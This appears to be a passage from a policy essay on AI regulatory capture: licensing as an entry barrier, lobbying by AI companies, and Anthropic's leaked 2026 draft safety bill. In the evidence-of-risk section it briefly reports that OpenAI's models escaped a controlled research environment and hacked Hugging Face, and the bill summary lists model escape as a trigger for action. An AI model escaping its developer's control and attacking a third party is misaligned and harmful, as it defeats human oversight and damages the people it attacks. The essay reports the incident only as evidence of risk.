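Even a cheap licence can exclude newcomers if the regulator can refuse it or take a long time to decide, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with airlines. The common reply is that the cost of training already keeps most newcomers away from the frontier, and another $20 million adds little to the costs of a company that must spend billions on computing. Amodei told Baker and Sacks, two investors who have criticised him, that the computing power needed to train and run strong models tends to concentrate economic power.

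This reply holds if a licence's only burden is money, but not if the licence also causes delay. A three-month wait for approval holds up everyone's new model, but an established company can keep selling its last one, while a newcomer may have nothing to sell. The reply also fails to account for the few challengers that can afford to train a frontier model. Incumbents have most reason to fear these firms, and a licence would bind them.

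Kahn argues that regulation and competition can coexist, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its health inspectors. A restaurant is much cheaper to open than a frontier AI company, so a rule that removes a few entrants does less damage in the restaurant business. His comparison refutes the general claim that safety regulation must produce a monopoly, but it cannot show how many AI companies would survive a licensing requirement.

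Safety demands could also make it easier for new companies to enter the market. In *Safety vs. Performance* (2024), Meena Jagadeesan, Michael Jordan and Jacob Steinhardt analyze a hypothetical market in which an established company and a newcomer each train a simple statistical model. Each company must balance performance against safety. The established company risks greater damage to its reputation, so it has to meet a stricter safety standard and give up some performance. That standard also slows its improvement as it gathers more data. The newcomer can match its performance with much less data, and in some cases needs only a finite amount even when the established company has an unlimited supply.

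The newcomer catches up because it is allowed to be less safe. The paper studies pressure from reputation, but a law that is strict with large companies and lenient with small ones could have the same effect. A uniform licence would remove the newcomer's advantage and better protect the public from unsafe entrants. Someone who supports size thresholds to protect competition is therefore accepting some additional risk from the exempt firms. The model can't be used to estimate how large that risk is in practice, because its companies fit linear regressions and a newcomer's only disadvantage is a lack of data.

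### Regulators will depend on the companies they regulate

Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI's technical complexity makes regulators depend on the industry for knowledge. A frontier developer knows how it trained its model and where the tests are weak. Even without a bribe, an official who has to ask the company what to measure may adopt tests that the company already passes and its competitors do not.

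Regulators do depend on the companies, but that is at least as strong a reason to build independent expertise as to have no rule. Without a regulator, the public relies even more on what companies choose to disclose. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call for Congress to create a new expert agency because the government has been stretching laws written for other industries and purposes.

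Experts are scarce, and many have ties to the leading companies. Amodei suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as one source of embedded evaluators. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Erickson adds that the experts advising a new agency would come from nonprofits whose donors include investors in Anthropic. Shared funding is a good reason to pay evaluators from public money or a levy on the whole industry, and to stop companies from choosing their own evaluators, though it does not prove that an evaluator will be lenient.

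Evaluators also need someone with the power to act on what they find. Amodei cited bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects that those supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank. A company can more easily ignore an evaluator who can only report problems. Karpf criticizes voluntary oversight and wants stronger rules, whereas Sacks uses the weakness of the evaluators to argue against the whole framework.

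### Companies that profit from a rule are unreliable witnesses

Finally, some critics question Amodei's motives. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* asks for "a modicum of skepticism" because he has so much money at stake in AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. In his newsletter, Karpf notes that Amodei's concern about the risks did not lead him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

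A company's warning about a danger deserves less weight when the remedy would also earn it money. But the motive of a rule's supporters doesn't settle whether the rule is good, which is why Carpenter and Moss do not accept motive as proof of capture. A self-interested company can still be right about the risk, and the government can act on its warning while rejecting its preferred remedy, which is the kind of position Noah takes.

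Many supporters of regulation have no evident stake in Anthropic's success. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September 2026 for a cabinet-level agency to police AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, often complains that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Erickson replies that part-owners of Anthropic also fund the AI safety movement, naming Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both early investors and large donors. These links are relevant to groups that depend on this money, but much less relevant to a senator or a professor who reached the same view without it. The donors may also have invested in Anthropic because they already worried about AI.

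Opponents of licensing also have financial interests, so dismissing arguments on that basis would exclude all but very few people on either side. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, and Sacks is also a venture investor. LeCun worked for Meta when it was giving away the weights of its models, and Ng runs a fund that builds AI companies. Aidan Gomez, who objected to the September proposals, is chief executive of Cohere, a rival developer.

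Dean Ball observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors. This record gives some reason to doubt that they want such barriers now. Ball opposes a central AI regulator, so he is not defending a policy he favours. But his observation covers decades in which most of these companies wanted the government to leave them alone, so it is weaker evidence about a company that now asks for mandatory testing.

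Ball has since faced the accusation himself. In June 2026 he and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, asked Congress to require audits of AI developers by independent expert bodies under government oversight. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* quotes only the sentence containing that request and treats it as proof that Anthropic was promoting regulatory capture. The sentence doesn't name a company, set a fee or specify which developers would be audited, so it cannot show whom the rule would protect.

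Some evidence of risk does not depend on trusting anyone who wants a licence. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold while it added safety controls. The incident was embarrassing and expensive for OpenAI, and it is a reason to take the danger seriously. But it does not show whether a licence would reduce that danger better than liability, incident reporting or a safety standard that any company can meet.

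## What have AI companies actually lobbied for?

Most of the lobbying on record by the largest AI companies has aimed at weaker rules, though Anthropic's record is mixed. If the entry-barrier account is right, these companies should instead be lobbying for strict rules that smaller rivals cannot meet.

### Two studies of industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them were sceptical of the idea. One said that AI developers had not yet managed to commercialise their products, so they had no market position to protect. The other thought regulatory barriers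 irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

The first reason no longer holds, since OpenAI and Anthropic now sell their models on a large scale. The second still holds to some extent, but not for challengers rich enough to train a frontier model. A former congressional staffer described a subtler motive, which is that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because this costs it nothing and forces its competitors to catch up.

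Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured. They also named 14 different goals that regulation should serve, which makes capture hard to diagnose, because a policy is captured only if it goes against the public interest. The experts gave these opinions when the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from lobbying and political donations to hype, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They also identified eleven recurring arguments that companies and officials used to justify such conduct. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, and none of the eleven was an argument for licences or stricter rules.

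The total of 249 is a count of tactics that reporters described, not of captured policies. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had assembled because it dealt with capture. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of those and in only 3 per cent of the other 75, which came from Reuters. Two people coded each article, and before they discussed their differences they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The list of mechanisms also includes breaches of copyright and privacy law, which may be serious but need not change any policy. Birhane and her co-authors acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs, yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency.

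*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether companies control regulators by supplying most of the technical information, one suspected channel of capture. If they do, their written comments on proposed rules should contain more of this information than other people's. In 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did in comments of the same length. This counts only against capture through public comments. It provides little evidence about private meetings and dinners, which several of the experts in the 2024 interviews mentioned.

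### Public positions and private lobbying

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is the best-known case of a company publicly asking for regulation while privately resisting it. In September 2022 it sent European Union officials a paper arguing that the proposed AI Act should not classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high-risk", a label that carries heavy duties. Time magazine obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and reported on it in June 2023, a month after Altman had proposed licensing to the Senate. The text the European Parliament approved that June did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. In May Altman had also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he withdrew the remark within days.

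The paper does not prove that Altman's Senate proposal was insincere. OpenAI wrote it eight months earlier to object to a label that would have covered many weak systems, whereas Altman wanted licences only for the most capable ones. But a company trying to keep out competitors had reason to welcome the label, since it would also have burdened smaller European rivals. Some of those rivals wanted weaker rules too. According to Wei and colleagues, the French developer Mistral lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it, with help from a former French digital minister. Companies also tried to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced.

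In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead in the technology. OpenAI had far more customers to protect than in 2023, so a licence that kept out newcomers would have been worth more to it. On the entry-barrier account, Altman's support for licensing should therefore have grown, but it declined.

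Birhane and colleagues note that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have also put tens of millions of dollars into super PACs that promote "industry-friendly policies". A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, campaigned against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

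The companies have also disagreed over state laws. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill stricter than the later SB 53. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the bill's enforcement, and after lawmakers adopted many of them, it said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. More recently, The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. All three companies would bear that cost, so size alone does not determine a company's position.

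A company's public positions can also understate its opposition to a rule, because it can support a bill in its own name while its trade association works against it. A congressional staffer told Wei that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and other experts said the biggest members may have the most control over what an association does.

### Anthropic's draft bill

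Anthropic's draft federal bill allows a closer comparison between a company's public statements and what it asked lawmakers for. In June 2026, the company told Congress not to override state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of the bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The company said the draft turned the proposals it had published in June into legislative text, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

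*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would inspect developers and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also preempt state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

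Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluation and preempt state laws such as SB 53. In Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the main complaints concern four differences or omissions:

- **Evaluators.** The FRONTIER Act sets standards for them, whereas Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Banning fees that depend on the result would not prevent this, because a developer could hire a more lenient auditor the next time.
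- **Court orders.** A judge would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.
- **State powers.** Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law.
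- **Later changes.** The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

Hashim also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a basis for discussion and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length and disputes it point by point. Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption clause so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said that the damage threshold came from California law and agreed that it was probably time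 to reconsider it. He conceded less on court orders, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, much as they do when the government acts on urgent workplace dangers.

Mowshowitz answered that a workplace hazard is an ordinary danger, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He added that even the workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order before the employer is heard. Cimino's comparison therefore supports involving a judge, but not making the government prove its full case before a model is taken down.

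The threshold is harder to defend as a trigger for emergency action. A rule that applies after a disaster can reasonably define it by deaths and dollars, but to block a release, officials must predict that level of harm. The Chinese journalist 陈 (2026) wrote in October, in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, that no publicly disclosed AI safety incident had reached the threshold, which would mean that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July also fell short.

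The same article nevertheless argues that the draft is an entry barrier, because companies already at the frontier could adapt most cheaply while latecomers would have to buy an expensive "ticket". Yet it also reports that Anthropic's June framework covered only developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and had either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. By its count, five companies met those thresholds: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. A newcomer would pay nothing until it was already very large. Cheap, self-certified audits would also be a weak barrier, and Anthropic could have raised its rivals' costs more by supporting the FRONTIER Act's standards for evaluators.

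The draft fits corrosive capture better, because it would have restricted the government's power over Anthropic and displaced stricter state laws. But it never became law, so at most it was an attempt at capture. In December Amodei admitted that the preemption clause was too broad and that the company should not have presented the text as a complete bill, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (凤凰网, 2026). He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation, and said it had always pursued the strongest rules it thought could pass. That explains a compromise on preemption, which some members of Congress insist on, but it is less convincing for the clauses on evaluators, because a bipartisan bill was already stricter.

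### Approval at officials' discretion

Fear of the government may also explain the draft. Hashim describes it as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. An informal approval process for frontier models emerged in the United States after an executive order in June 2026. Mowshowitz says the government can in practice already take a model down first and argue about it later, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5. He supports the government having that power, but says officials used it in an ad hoc way that damaged relations with allies and confidence in American technology.

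The economist Fred McChesney described the danger of such power in 1987. Most work on rent-seeking had studied what firms pay to obtain favours, but McChesney pointed out that politicians can also threaten to take away profits a firm already earns, then accept something in return for not doing so. He called this rent extraction. One of his examples was a federal rule on used-car sales, which Congress vetoed in 1982 after car dealers had contributed to many of its members.

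Suppose an official can delay a new model at a cost of $60 million to its developer. The developer would rather make any concession worth less than that, such as a campaign donation, a discounted government contract or public support for the administration. If the concession costs $40 million, the developer avoids the larger loss but is still $40 million worse off than if the official had lacked the power to delay the model. In lobbying records this spending could look the same as an attempt to buy a favour, although the developer has gained nothing it did not have before.

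Rules written by industry and approval at an official's discretion carry different risks. A company that drafts a rule can skew it in its own favour, but other people can read the text and object, as they did in October. An official with discretion can threaten a company without putting anything in writing, and such threats work best when the official does not have to give reasons or meet a published standard. The case-by-case import licences that Krueger studied likewise gave firms a reason to court officials. In an informal process, an official who can delay one developer can also favour another by speeding up its approval. This does not prove that American officials have extracted anything from AI companies.

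Anthropic's court-order clause would make threats less credible, because an official acting alone could not stop a model. It would also slow the response to a real emergency. Mowshowitz prefers a formal power to take a model down immediately, followed by a quick challenge in court. This would leave officials some room for threats, but only until a judge heard the case.

### Can the accusation be tested?

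Critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for supporting regulation, and then for proposing regulation that was too weak. Each charge could be true, but if any position a company takes counts as proof, the accusation doesn't predict which positions the company will take. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a critic expects self-interested and sincere companies alike to support half of all safety bills and oppose the other half. The critic then can't infer anything about a company's motives from the fact that it opposed a bill.

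The problem disappears once the critic says which kind of capture is at work. Entry-barrier capture, corrosive capture and sincere concern lead to different predictions:

| What to observe | Entry-barrier capture | Corrosive capture | Sincere concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for small developers | The company resists them | It accepts them, and may seek one for itself | It accepts them where the risk is low |
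| An equally safe rule that more firms can meet | It prefers the more exclusive rule | It prefers whichever binds it less | It supports the more open rule |
| Tougher enforcement against all frontier developers | It supports this if rivals would suffer more | It tries to weaken or delay this | It supports this even at a cost to itself |
| Private drafts compared with public positions | They add burdens for newcomers | They are weaker | They broadly match |

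No single observation can settle whether a company is sincere, because a sincere company may oppose a badly written bill and a self-interested one may support a costly rule to improve its reputation. A company might also want rules that are strict for followers and lax for leaders, which would combine both forms of capture. Comparing what a rule would require each developer to change can test for this too. If the rule requires only what the leaders already do, it fits the motive that the former congressional staffer described.

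OpenAI's lobbying in Europe and Altman's 2025 testimony count against entry-barrier capture. They fit corrosive capture, but someone who sincerely thought the rules harmful would have acted the same way. Anthropic's support for exemptions also counts against entry-barrier capture. Its draft bill is evidence of corrosive capture because the private text was weaker than the company's public position, though a sincere fear of abuse by officials could explain part of the difference. Anthropic's response to a proposal like Mowshowitz's, for an immediate but temporary halt with prompt review by a judge, would help distinguish these explanations. A company worried mainly about abuse should accept such a proposal, whereas one that wanted to avoid regulation would probably still object.

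Critics can check Anthropic's lobbying against the more specific commitments in Amodei's December statement. He committed the company to supporting mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access similar to employees', waiting periods to slow AI that improves itself, and a power to block dangerous models. He also said that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. If the company or its trade associations lobby for a federal law that stops states from going further, they will be working against that commitment.
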